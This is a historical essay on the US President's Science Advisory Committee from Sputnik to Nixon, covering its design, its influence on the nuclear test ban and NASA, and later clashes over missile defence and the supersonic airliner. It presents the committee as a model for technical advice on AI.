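# The President's Science Advisory Committee after Sputnik as a model for advice on AI

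## How Sputnik brought scientists into the White House

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was a part-time committee of outside scientists and engineers who advised the US president directly from 1957 to 1973. President Dwight Eisenhower set it up weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. At the same time, he created the post of full-time White House science adviser, whose holder also chaired the committee. PSAC contributed to the nuclear test ban and the founding of NASA, the civilian space agency, before President Richard Nixon abolished it.

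The committee comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because presidents again have to make decisions about a fast-moving technology that affects national security, and most of the leading experts work for the companies that build it. PSAC is the best-known American attempt to give a president technical advice from people who did not run the programmes they assessed.

### A committee with little access

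American scientists emerged from the Second World War with enormous prestige for building radar and the atomic bomb, but within a few years they had lost much of their influence at the top of government. The historian Alex Roland describes this decline in his introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986), a guide to the committee's records. The military services and the Atomic Energy Commission each appointed their own scientific advisers, and Roland thinks the services bent the advice to their own purposes. The commission's advisers unanimously opposed a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Harry Truman ordered the work in January 1950 without questioning them.

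William Golden, an investment banker working as a government consultant, recommended that same year that the president have a science adviser supported by a committee. Truman instead created the Science Advisory Committee (SAC) in April 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that planned for a war economy. This left several layers of bureaucracy between the scientists and him. Truman seldom consulted the committee, which rarely offered advice unasked. Its members nearly resigned together, but decided to wait and see whether Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, would make better use of them.

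In 1954, three years before Sputnik, James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began a study for President Eisenhower of how to protect the country from a surprise nuclear attack. Killian was an administrator, not a scientist or engineer. According to MIT (2026), he organised 42 scientists and engineers into three panels, on offensive forces, continental defence and intelligence. Between September 1954 and February 1955 they held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations and had unrestricted access to every defence project and plan. Their 190-page report reached Eisenhower on 14 February 1955. The panels urged the National Security Council to make the intercontinental missile an effort "of highest priority", in a passage reproduced by the Air Force Historical Foundation.

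Killian and Edwin Land, the Polaroid co-founder who led the intelligence panel, made two of the boldest proposals to Eisenhower in person rather than in the written report. They proposed submarines that could fire missiles and the U-2, a spy plane that could fly very high over Soviet territory. Eisenhower agreed to both and asked that the U-2 be kept out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy. MIT has an obvious interest in the reputation of Killian, its former president, but Eisenhower plainly trusted the two men if he approved a secret aircraft on the advice of a camera inventor and a university head, more than two years before Sputnik. He had also hoped that scientists would settle the rivalries among the armed services, but the historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT that those rivalries had worsened within a couple of years.

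SAC itself also met with the president occasionally. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records one such meeting, on 29 March. Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who chaired the committee, opened by asking what Eisenhower had in mind for it. He warned that the Defense Department was doing less basic research because its budget stayed flat while costs rose. Land said that only the president could give research its proper emphasis. Eisenhower accepted that basic research mattered but kept asking how much of it was the federal government's job and how much belonged to universities and industry, and he made no commitment.

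### The meeting of 15 October 1957

Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. It weighed 84 kilograms and only transmitted a radio beep, but a rocket that could lift it could presumably carry a nuclear warhead a long way. Eisenhower knew from secret intelligence that the Soviet lead was smaller than the public feared, but he could not say so. He did not start out wanting a science adviser. When a reporter asked whether he might name one, he replied, "I hadn't thought of that." Time's *Turnabout* quoted the reply a few weeks later, after he had named one.

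The idea came from SAC. Newspapers expected its members to talk to the president about hardware. The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Scientists Plan Discussions on Missiles* (1957) listed satellites and ballistic missiles as the agenda. Fourteen people attended for the committee, led by Rabi. Killian, Jerome Wiesner, Jerrold Zacharias and Albert Hill came from MIT, the physicist Hans Bethe from Cornell, Land from Polaroid and James Fisk from Bell Laboratories. Detlev Bronk, Caryl Haskins and Lloyd Berkner headed scientific institutions. The government officials were Alan Waterman, director of the National Science Foundation, and Herbert Scoville of the Central Intelligence Agency. David Beckler came as staff. Robert Cutler and Andrew Goodpaster, two generals on Eisenhower's staff, also attended, and Goodpaster took the minutes.

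Eisenhower asked whether the Soviet Union was outdistancing American science. Rabi answered that the United States still had some advantages, but that the Soviets had gained great momentum and could pass it, much as America had once overtaken Western Europe. Land said that Soviet schools were teaching young people to enjoy science, while Americans concentrated on mass-producing things they already knew how to make. He asked whether the president could inspire the country to take up science as an adventure. Eisenhower liked the idea and said he wanted Americans to have the same attitude toward science as they had toward athletics, but that one speech would not be enough.

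Rabi then urged Eisenhower to appoint a scientific adviser, because many of the policy questions reaching the president had a strong scientific component. Eisenhower acknowledged that this might be good. Killian added that the adviser would need a committee to back him up, and Eisenhower agreed. Killian also wanted someone to bring the government's research programmes into focus, which he thought called for leadership more than money. According to Roland's introduction to Lester, Eisenhower himself suggested that he might need a scientific counterpart to his Council of Economic Advisers.

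Bethe later remembered the meeting as an unforgettable hour in which Eisenhower grasped the case at once and told an aide to act on it. Goodpaster's minutes are more restrained and record only that Eisenhower agreed in principle. *Sputnik and Space Race*, from the Eisenhower Library, lists the minutes under 16 October, the day after the meeting, so they are probably a better guide than Bethe's memory to what Eisenhower committed himself to. He acted within about three weeks.

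### The speech and the move to the White House

On 7 November Eisenhower gave a radio and television address from the Oval Office titled "Science in National Security". He denied that Sputnik was a military defeat and called for more attention to research and education. He also announced Killian's appointment as science adviser, which the historian Zuoyue Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, considers perhaps the most significant step announced that night.

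Physics Today's *An Emerging Science Policy*, from December 1957, mentions demands for something much bigger, with a cabinet-level secretary of scientific research and a single missile project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Eisenhower gave Killian no such powers, and authority over missiles went to William Holaday, a Pentagon official. Killian was to help the president follow through on improving the country's defences, with a small staff and an advisory group that Eisenhower described as "reporting to him and to me". But Time counted Killian among the handful of people, including Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who could see the president immediately. A month later Eisenhower gave him a formal mandate in a letter. Wang reports that Eisenhower directed him to focus chiefly on the use of science in national security, and also to give American science a greater sense of direction.

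Two Eisenhower Library guides disagree about when SAC moved into the White House. *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) dates the move to 21 November, while *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), the guide to the committee's own papers, dates it to 29 November. The 1977 guide also says Eisenhower created Killian's office on 3 November, four days before the speech. Both guides say Eisenhower enlarged SAC and renamed it PSAC when it moved, and the notes of its regular meetings begin in December.

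### How the committee worked

PSAC had eighteen members, who served set terms, kept their jobs in universities and companies, and met every month except August. They chose Killian, the president's full-time science adviser, as their chairman. When he resigned in 1959, George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, took over both jobs. The adviser and the committee shared a small professional staff.

Small panels did most of the detailed work. A few members would take up a subject, consult specialists from industry, universities and government, and bring a detailed report to the whole committee, which passed the results to the agencies concerned. About half of the studies dealt with national security, according to the Eisenhower Library. The rest covered subjects such as oceanography, graduate education and particle physics, and one panel compared Soviet and American computers. The panels remained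 important to the end. Herbert Friedman (1972) wrote *Organization and Work of PSAC* as a memorandum to Beckler, by then the committee's long-serving executive officer. He agreed with colleagues that the panels were the most purposeful part of the operation, but thought it impractical to ask individual members for more panel work, which is a limit of relying on people with other jobs.

Members could work on secret questions because they had security clearance. The adviser's Top Secret files at the Eisenhower Library include PSAC panel reports on disarmament and on limiting nuclear tests. Without clearance, the committee could have commented on little beyond what the Pentagon chose to publish.

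The chairman had far more direct access to the president than the full committee did. The committee met with Eisenhower about once a year, while Killian, by MIT's account, saw him almost daily. At a 1984 discussion, published as *President's Science Advisory Committee Revisited* (1986), Rabi, Goodpaster and other veterans of the arrangement praised having both the adviser and the committee report directly to the president. They argued for restoring such a structure, though they were judging their own work.

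The committee also had no operating responsibilities, such as running laboratories or buying weapons, so it had nothing to lose by finding that a missile would not work. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel explain the value of this in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974). They argue that a decision maker usually has plenty of information from his own staff and from contractors, and needs outside advisers for analysis and criticism. Bureaucracies tend to deceive themselves, and an adviser who can go around the usual channels gives the leader some protection against that.

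The committee had no programmes, but its members could still have interests. Its files at the Eisenhower Library contain correspondence about conflicts of interest, including a memorandum in the folder of James Doolittle, a vice president of Shell Oil. Roland, who admires PSAC, concedes in his introduction to Lester that the scientists were more self-serving on science policy, where the question was often how much money research should get.

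For later comparison with bodies that advise on AI, the design comes down to six features:

- The members were part-time and came from outside government.
- Specialist panels did the studies and could draw on people who were not members.
- Members had clearance to see secret material.
- The chairman was also the president's full-time science adviser.
- Adviser and committee reported directly to the president.
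- The committee had no programmes of its own to defend.

### Technological skepticism and the choice of advisers

A committee with all six features could still give bad advice, or advice that the president had in effect ordered. Its members' outlook also mattered. Wang calls PSAC's outlook "technological skepticism", the recognition that technical fixes are of limited use for social and political problems. For example, a new weapon would not by itself make the country safe if the other side could respond with one of its own.

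The same scientists lobbied hard for federal money for basic research. Wang argues that this was not inconsistent, because they believed that people who understood the underlying science could better see when a proposed technology would disappoint, and that civilian research gave scientists somewhere to work that the military did not control. In March 1957 Eisenhower had wondered where Washington's responsibility stopped, but in 1960 he told PSAC, "I am convinced that basic research is a federal responsibility." The scientists' argument is strong, but it was also convenient for professors, and Roland found them least impartial in this area.

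It is unclear how much of this skepticism was the committee's own and how much was Eisenhower's, because in 1957 he could choose among scientists who disagreed sharply. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, called Sputnik a defeat worse than Pearl Harbor and wanted a large expansion of nuclear weapons. More moderate scientists saw it as a warning about research and education. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) for 29 October, nine days before the speech, Rabi told Eisenhower that he had made a great mistake in accepting the views of Teller and his ally Ernest Lawrence on nuclear matters. When Eisenhower asked whether the rival groups respected each other, Rabi said only that they had known one another for twenty years or more.

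Eisenhower then picked Killian, a leader of the moderates, and moderates dominated PSAC. Wang writes that the president knew they were more sympathetic to arms control than Teller's side, so his choice of advisers partly determined the advice he got. Veterans who remembered PSAC as non-political were right that it wasn't partisan, since at least half the members were reportedly Democrats serving a Republican. But the selection clearly favored one side of the largest nuclear question of the day. The president also influenced the scientists. Kistiakowsky wrote that he joined the committee thinking of himself as a technician who carried out other people's policies, and that talking with Eisenhower made him ask what the policies were for.

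Eisenhower chose scientific advisers he found congenial, but they still changed his mind about basic research and about who should run the space programme. He had at first wanted the Defense Department to run it.

In his farewell address in January 1961, Eisenhower gave his famous warning about the "military-industrial complex". He also warned that public policy could "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite", which is rather puzzling given this history. Many listeners concluded that he had turned against science and his own advisers, and Eisenhower was dismayed when Kistiakowsky told him so. In Kistiakowsky's account for the committee, which Wang quotes, the president said he had meant the scientists and engineers tied to the arms industry, and had tried to distinguish them from true research. He complained about page after page of advertisements that equated science with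 better missiles. He also worried that universities were competing for military contracts and drawing their researchers away from basic work.

Kistiakowsky had good reason to want this reading to be true, but it fits what Eisenhower had been doing for three years. It is also somewhat awkward for the committee, because Killian's university, MIT, had run Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded air-defence research centre, since 1951, and four of the fourteen people who met with Eisenhower on 15 October 1957 worked at MIT.

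## What PSAC changed: the nuclear test ban and the space programme

PSAC's influence on Eisenhower is clearest in his 1958 decisions to negotiate an end to nuclear testing and to put space exploration under a civilian agency. He had wanted a test ban for some time but was not sure he could defend one. He initially preferred to put the military in charge of space, but the scientists recommended a civilian agency.

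### What Eisenhower had heard about a test ban

Public alarm about testing grew after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific killed one man on a Japanese fishing boat and made several others seriously ill. According to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, by the physicist John Rigden (2007), Eisenhower was asking by mid-1955 why the country needed more bombs. He put the question to Lewis Strauss, the financier who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss opposed a ban, as did Teller and Lawrence, who joined him in a meeting with the president. Rigden quotes Teller as calling a halt "a crime against humanity". Rigden dates that meeting to June 1955, but State Department records show that it took place in 1957. The *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of the weapons physicists, give the day as 24 June.

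Teller and Lawrence offered a hydrogen bomb that would be "95% clean", or nearly free of fallout. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the technical side of the negotiations, point out that only a very powerful bomb exploded very high in the atmosphere could come near that figure. But Eisenhower had no science adviser of his own to check the claim, and two days after the meeting he told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb".

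SAC made the case for stopping nuclear tests on 29 October 1957, at the meeting where Rabi complained about Teller and Lawrence's influence. Its members believed Soviet missile warheads had a defect, which the Soviets would discover if they kept testing. Rabi said more tests would give the United States better weapons but would also let the Soviets catch up. He asked only for a study. According to the State Department record, Eisenhower replied that he had often favoured stopping while ahead, to freeze the American advantage. But he worried about explaining such a sudden reversal to the public and to allies, and he wanted the rival scientists to consider whether the Soviets could test in secret.

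### The Bethe panel and PSAC's recommendation

On 6 January 1958 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the disagreement among experts greatly concerned him. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, had proposed a two-year halt with eight to twelve inspection stations in the Soviet Union. Strauss replied that Teller and Lawrence thought several score were necessary. Eisenhower remarked that Stassen believed one group of scientists and Strauss another. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1958), Killian advised against any new proposal until highly qualified people had made an up-to-date technical appraisal. Eisenhower left the existing policy in place and approved studies of three questions:

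- What would the United States lose if all nuclear tests stopped on particular dates?
- What would the Soviet Union lose if tests stopped on the same dates?
- Was it technically feasible to monitor a halt, and what would the inspection system look like?

Hans Bethe chaired the panel that took up these questions. The nine other members came from the weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, so the panel was not made up of test-ban supporters. The source notes to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, part of the State Department's published diplomatic records, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, list the members' names.

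The panel reported on 27 March. Its members thought that about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China could detect and identify nuclear explosions there, except for some small ones underground. Inspectors would also need immediate access to suspicious sites, and aircraft would sometimes have to fly over. Earthquakes were the main difficulty, because the two countries had some 2,500 a year above a size that is still classified, and the panel expected about 300 of them to remain unidentified. The *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, published in declassified form in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, also warned that an underground explosion surrounded by compressible material might give a much weaker signal than the panel predicted, though only further nuclear tests could settle how much weaker.

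The members could not agree on whether a halt to testing would leave the United States better or worse off militarily, but PSAC did reach a judgement. It met at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April and, with one dissenting vote, recommended in principle that testing stop after that year's Hardtack series. The committee expected the American lead in warheads to last at least several years under a monitored halt, but not if testing continued.

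Killian had to defend this conclusion on 26 April against Strauss and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense. Dulles enclosed a record of the discussion in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958). Killian doubted that marginal improvements in weapons justified five more years of testing. Quarles accepted that the United States was ahead but said the two countries needed different weapons, so a halt would not affect them equally. Dulles was more worried that Japan, Germany and Britain would drift away unless Washington took a visible step towards disarmament.

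Richards and Zavales criticise the Bethe panel for making political judgements with no diplomats or political scientists among its members. The criticism applies more to PSAC's recommendation than to the panel's report, which left the overall judgement open. Technical expertise can help estimate how likely a monitoring network is to detect a secret test, but not decide how much risk of missing one the country should accept.

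PSAC also did not cause Eisenhower's first approach to the Soviets. Dulles had suggested to Eisenhower a two-year halt in testing shortly before the Soviet Union announced its own halt on 31 March, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* in Foreign Relations of the United States. Eisenhower then wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering technical work on monitoring a ban. The *Editorial Note* in the same series dates the letter to 8 April, the day PSAC's meeting in Puerto Rico began. PSAC gave Eisenhower scientific support for something he already wanted, so Strauss could no longer speak as if the best-informed physicists were all on his side.

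### The Conference of Experts

Khrushchev accepted the offer in May, and scientists from both blocs met in Geneva on 1 July as the Conference of Experts. James Fisk, a PSAC member, led the American delegation. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat.

The experts expected little trouble with explosions in the air or the ocean, which produce sound waves that travel a long way. A deeply buried explosion produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The only accepted way to tell the two apart was by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves down. This method works only if several stations can pick out that first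 small movement from the background noise.

The size of the network depended on how small an explosion the experts wanted to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90 percent of events at five kilotons. In August the conference recommended a system based on his plan. Estimates of how many five-kiloton events a year would remain unidentified, and so need inspection, ranged from 20 to 100. The two sides did not settle whether the Soviets could veto an inspection.

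Eisenhower acted on the experts' conclusion at once. On 22 August he proposed that formal negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviets did not resume theirs. Time reported that he later extended the halt over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Why the experts' conclusion weakened

Everything the experts had said about underground nuclear explosions depended on one test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier that the United States set off in Nevada in September 1957. In October 1958, just before the negotiations opened, the United States carried out eight more underground explosions in a series called Hardtack II. Two of them gave enough seismic data to check the estimates.

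The largest waves were only about 60 percent as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier. A five-kiloton explosion therefore resembled a weaker earthquake than the experts had assumed. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so many more natural tremors could look like a test. The first movement of the ground was also smaller than expected, which made it harder to show that any particular tremor was an earthquake. Seismologists concluded that the experts' claims about five-kiloton explosions applied instead to explosions of about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

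Killian and Fisk took the bad news to the other agencies themselves on 30 December, with five options that PSAC had drawn up. The government could ban only atmospheric tests, improve the network, use inspections more effectively, permit underground tests below a certain size, or give up on a ban. The *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, reproduces the options and a letter from the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to start by banning only atmospheric tests. The American negotiators told the Soviets about the new data in January 1959. The Soviets refused to consider them, saying that the Americans had used different seismometers from those specified at Geneva.

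Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, then found what looked like a way to cheat on a test ban. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, sending out strong seismic waves. If a country set off the bomb in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be too low to cause this damage, and the rock would spring back. Latter calculated that the cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, enough to hide all but the largest tests.

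Killian asked Lloyd Berkner, one of the scientists who had met with Eisenhower after Sputnik, to chair a panel on both problems. The panel reported on 16 March 1959. Its members thought they could solve most of the problem raised by the Hardtack data. Each post would need 100 seismometers instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events. They had no remedy for Latter's cavity, but thought it would probably weaken a signal only about tenfold. They also recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, up from about $0.7 million. The government spent the money, partly on a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations.

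Killian told the president in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that, without further tests, nobody could give a firm estimate of how well the Geneva system would work underground. He argued that no monitoring system would be perfect and that the most one could do was make cheating very costly and uncertain. He suggested falling back on a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Eisenhower was already coming round to a treaty that left out underground and space tests, as he told Christian Herter, who was standing in for Dulles, in March, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He was worried about strontium 90, a radioactive substance in fallout, but thought the biggest gain would be an inspection system that both sides trusted. On 13 April he proposed a limited treaty, which Khrushchev rejected.

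Late in 1959 Bethe helped present Latter's theory to the Soviets in Geneva. He recalled that they "seemed stunned", since the theory implied the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Bethe was among PSAC's firmest opponents of unlimited testing and, to his credit, he explained the best technical argument against his own position.

### From the U-2 to the treaty of 1963

The two sides came close to a deal in early 1960. In February the United States proposed to ban all the tests it thought it could monitor, which left out underground explosions below seismic magnitude 4.75, then thought to equal about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted that limit in March, provided that nobody carried out smaller tests for the time being. On 1 May they shot down a U-2, the spy plane that Killian and Land had urged on Eisenhower years earlier. Rigden blames this incident for Eisenhower's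 failure to get a treaty. It did harm, but the negotiators were still exchanging proposals later that month. When John Kennedy won the election in November, the negotiators had still not agreed on the number of control posts or on when inspections would begin.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because officials still thought seismologists could not monitor them well enough. The treaty dealt with most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because testing moved underground. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades. The treaty was closer to the first step that the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted in December 1958 than to the halt PSAC had recommended in April 1958.

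Later research was more favourable to PSAC. By the early 1970s it was clear that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 a year could be. An explosion of magnitude 4.75 at the main Soviet test site turned out to have a yield of only about 2.5 kilotons. The optimists of 1958 were nearer the truth than the people who corrected them, but they had based their conclusion on a single underground nuclear test, and Eisenhower had no way of knowing in 1959 which scientists were right.

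### A civilian space agency

PSAC changed Eisenhower's mind about who should run the space programme. He at first preferred the Defense Department because he worried that a race to match Soviet "stunts" would harm national security and the economy. He resisted calls for lunar probes by saying that the country had no enemy on the Moon. According to Wang, Killian and PSAC persuaded him that military control would restrict and militarise scientific research in space and make it harder to work with other countries. They recommended building a new agency out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an existing civilian body, and letting the Pentagon keep its military space projects.

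The scientists did not object to military uses of space as such. On 7 February 1958 Killian and Land brought Eisenhower a proposal for a spy satellite that would circle the Earth three times and then eject a capsule containing its photographs. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) shows that they had already discussed it with the secretary of defense and the head of the CIA. Eisenhower could accept their advice more easily because he did not have to choose between science and reconnaissance.

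PSAC made its case to the public in March 1958 with a short booklet, *Introduction to Outer Space*, which Eisenhower released with his endorsement. The committee gave four reasons for going into space: the urge to explore, defence, national prestige and new opportunities for science. It was sceptical of putting weapons in orbit or on the Moon because it thought the Earth was a better place to launch them from. It also pointed out that sending information through space would be far cheaper than sending people. Its rough timetable put human journeys to the Moon well after the first scientific satellites.

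Eisenhower asked Congress for the new agency in April and signed the law in July, and NASA opened on 1 October 1958. The United States would almost certainly have started some kind of space programme after Sputnik even without PSAC, because the public and Congress were demanding one. But Killian and his committee strongly influenced the decision to put a civilian agency in charge.

### The Moon

PSAC had much less success restraining human spaceflight. In December 1960 a panel under the chemist Donald Hornig estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost between $26 billion and $38 billion, when NASA's annual budget was about $1 billion. The panel did not think science alone could justify sending people into space. Eisenhower agreed and left office in January without approving any human flights beyond Project Mercury, the programme to put the first Americans into orbit.

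Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had served on PSAC under Eisenhower and had similar doubts. But in April 1961 the Soviet Union sent the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. The panel's estimate held up well, since the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. Kennedy wanted the landing mainly for prestige, though, and scientists had no special standing to tell a president how much prestige was worth.

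## Why Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, and what replaced it

PSAC had no legal right to the president's attention, and it lost most of it in the decade after Eisenhower left office. Kennedy stayed close to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, even though they disagreed about the Moon program. Johnson and Nixon were less interested in the scientists' views, which the scientists increasingly expressed in public.

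### A bigger job and a distracted president

In 1962 Kennedy created the Office of Science and Technology (OST), which gave the science adviser a larger staff and the task of evaluating research programmes across the government. The task had belonged to the National Science Foundation, the agency that funds university research. Kennedy moved it because the foundation had the same rank as the agencies it was supposed to evaluate, according to his statement quoted by the federal judge David Bazelon (1971) in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*. The plan appealed to Congress for a different reason. Science advisers had been unavailable to its committees because their advice to the president was confidential, but a House committee expected OST's director to answer questions. From then on, the same person advised the president in private, chaired PSAC and ran an office that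 owed information to Congress.

PSAC's own agenda also grew. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served two terms on the committee, recalls in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that it had about a dozen panels at any one time, with ten to fifteen people on each. He once handed out photocopies of Rachel Carson's magazine articles on pesticides at a meeting, and PSAC's report on that subject became the success story in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*. But the wider agenda brought in members from medicine, the social sciences and industry. Rigden reports that David Beckler, the committee's executive officer, thought an unusually effective team had become a collection of specialists. Beckler may be right, though physicists alone could hardly have written a good report on pesticides.

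Johnson had quarrelled with the scientists before he became president. Wiesner says in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* that most of them had opposed the crash programme to put people in space, and that he himself had opposed a supersonic airliner that Johnson wanted.

The Vietnam War made relations worse. In the summer of 1966 Jason, a group of academic scientists separate from PSAC, secretly studied the bombing of North Vietnam and concluded that it was ineffective. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara passed their conclusions to Johnson, but the bombing continued. The military did adopt part of the scientists' alternative, an electronic barrier along South Vietnam's northern borders. One leader of the study resigned from all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he told Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Advisor's Dilemma*.

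Three PSAC panels also worked on the Vietnam War, but they did not always reach the people who ran it. In a December 1969 letter, Garwin complained that Chester Cooper, who had handled Vietnam on the White House national security staff, had not known that PSAC existed, although it met in the building where he worked.

### Missile defence

An antiballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming nuclear warheads. Eisenhower and Kennedy both declined to deploy one after hearing from their scientists. Garwin recalls that the Army had a system ready every year, and that PSAC's Strategic Military Panel told the president each time that an enemy could defeat it with decoys, new tactics or sheer numbers.

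In October 1965 the panel, chaired by the Princeton physicist Marvin Goldberger, reviewed a missile defence plan aimed mainly at China, which had tested its first nuclear device a year earlier. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr 2000), a collection of declassified documents, summarises the panel's objections that China could put its money into cruise missiles or submarines instead, and that the Soviet Union would respond with more missiles and better decoys. McNamara accepted the argument and the project slowed down.

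By 1967 the Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow, and Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American one. McNamara invited every past and current presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to meet with Johnson. All except John Foster, the research director at the time, argued against deployment, but Johnson was unmoved. That September Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence a campaign issue. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system against China. In the same speech he cited the advisers' unanimous opposition to a heavy system against the Soviet Union. Primack and von Hippel (1974) point out in *Advice and Dissent* that he did not mention that all except Foster had also opposed the light one.

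Some of the scientists then took their case to the public. In March 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe published an article in *Scientific American*. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* describes it as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. A year later Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, testified against the system before a Senate subcommittee.

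President Nixon announced on 14 March 1969 that he would deploy much the same system under the name Safeguard, with the missiles moved away from cities. The administration consulted PSAC three days later. When senators asked which independent scientists had helped with the decision, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Panofsky, who thought Safeguard was unwise, testified two days later that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour.

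A similar dispute arose in 1970, when Foster told the senators that a committee including opponents of Safeguard had found that the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Two of its members, Goldberger and the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, wrote that they had endorsed no such finding. Goldberger testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any direction. The Pentagon released the committee's report, which recommended a cheaper way of defending American missile bases.

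In January 1970 DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent the White House a report in which PSAC's panel concluded that Safeguard would save few American missiles from a Soviet attack. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on his aide's summary, "we must get PSAC out of strategy." Kissinger wanted Safeguard partly as something to trade in arms control talks, and it did not have to work very well for that purpose. In 1972 the two countries agreed to strict limits on missile defences, which gives his reasoning some support. But Burr's documents show a Soviet negotiator telling the Americans in November 1969 that such systems should be curbed.

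### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to paying for a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound. He told Congress that the project might have to stop if the technical problems proved too hard, the aircraft could not make money or its sonic booms disturbed people too much. In *The Supersonic Transport*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) argue that all three had happened by 1969. Boeing's design had grown to 750,000 pounds, more than double the original target. When accelerating, the plane would produce a stronger boom than one that Kennedy's proposal had compared to thunder at close range. Residents of Oklahoma City had filed more than 15,000 complaints after the government exposed them to weaker booms eight times a day for five months.

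Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office. Government officials carried out one, and DuBridge asked Garwin to lead a panel of outside experts for the other. Both were unfavourable, and Garwin's panel recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. In September 1969 Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' papers released, but the White House kept the Garwin Report secret.

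DuBridge had privately advised against a subsidy, but he defended the project once Nixon had decided, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." He also wrote to Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin Report was "highly critical".

Several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. He described how the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed the contract each time Boeing failed to meet it. He also calculated that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. Rigden mistakenly attributes Garwin's denunciation of the SST to PSAC's chairman. Garwin was an ordinary member, and DuBridge and his successor as chairman, Edward David, both supported the SST publicly.

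In 1970 the House approved money for the SST by only four votes, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Both houses voted to end the project in March 1971. Garwin's inside knowledge drew attention to his testimony, but William Shurcliff was perhaps the most effective scientist in the campaign. He ran a citizens' group against sonic booms in his spare time and used only public information. Primack and von Hippel think Congress stopped paying mainly because it wanted the money for other things, and that expert testimony settled the decision.

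Meanwhile Gary Soucie, who directed the environmental group Friends of the Earth, had sued for the Garwin Report under the Freedom of Information Act, together with a Sierra Club representative. A district court dismissed the suit on the grounds that the report belonged to the president. In April 1971 the appeals court reversed that decision in *Soucie v. David*. Judge Bazelon reasoned that OST did more than advise the president, because it had inherited from NSF the duty to evaluate federal programmes, partly for the benefit of Congress. OST was therefore an agency, and the report was one of its records. The government could still withhold opinions and recommendations, but generally not facts, and the district court would have to decide which parts were exempt. It never did, because the government released the report that August, five months after the SST programme ended, as Environmental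 Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) records.

### How the end came

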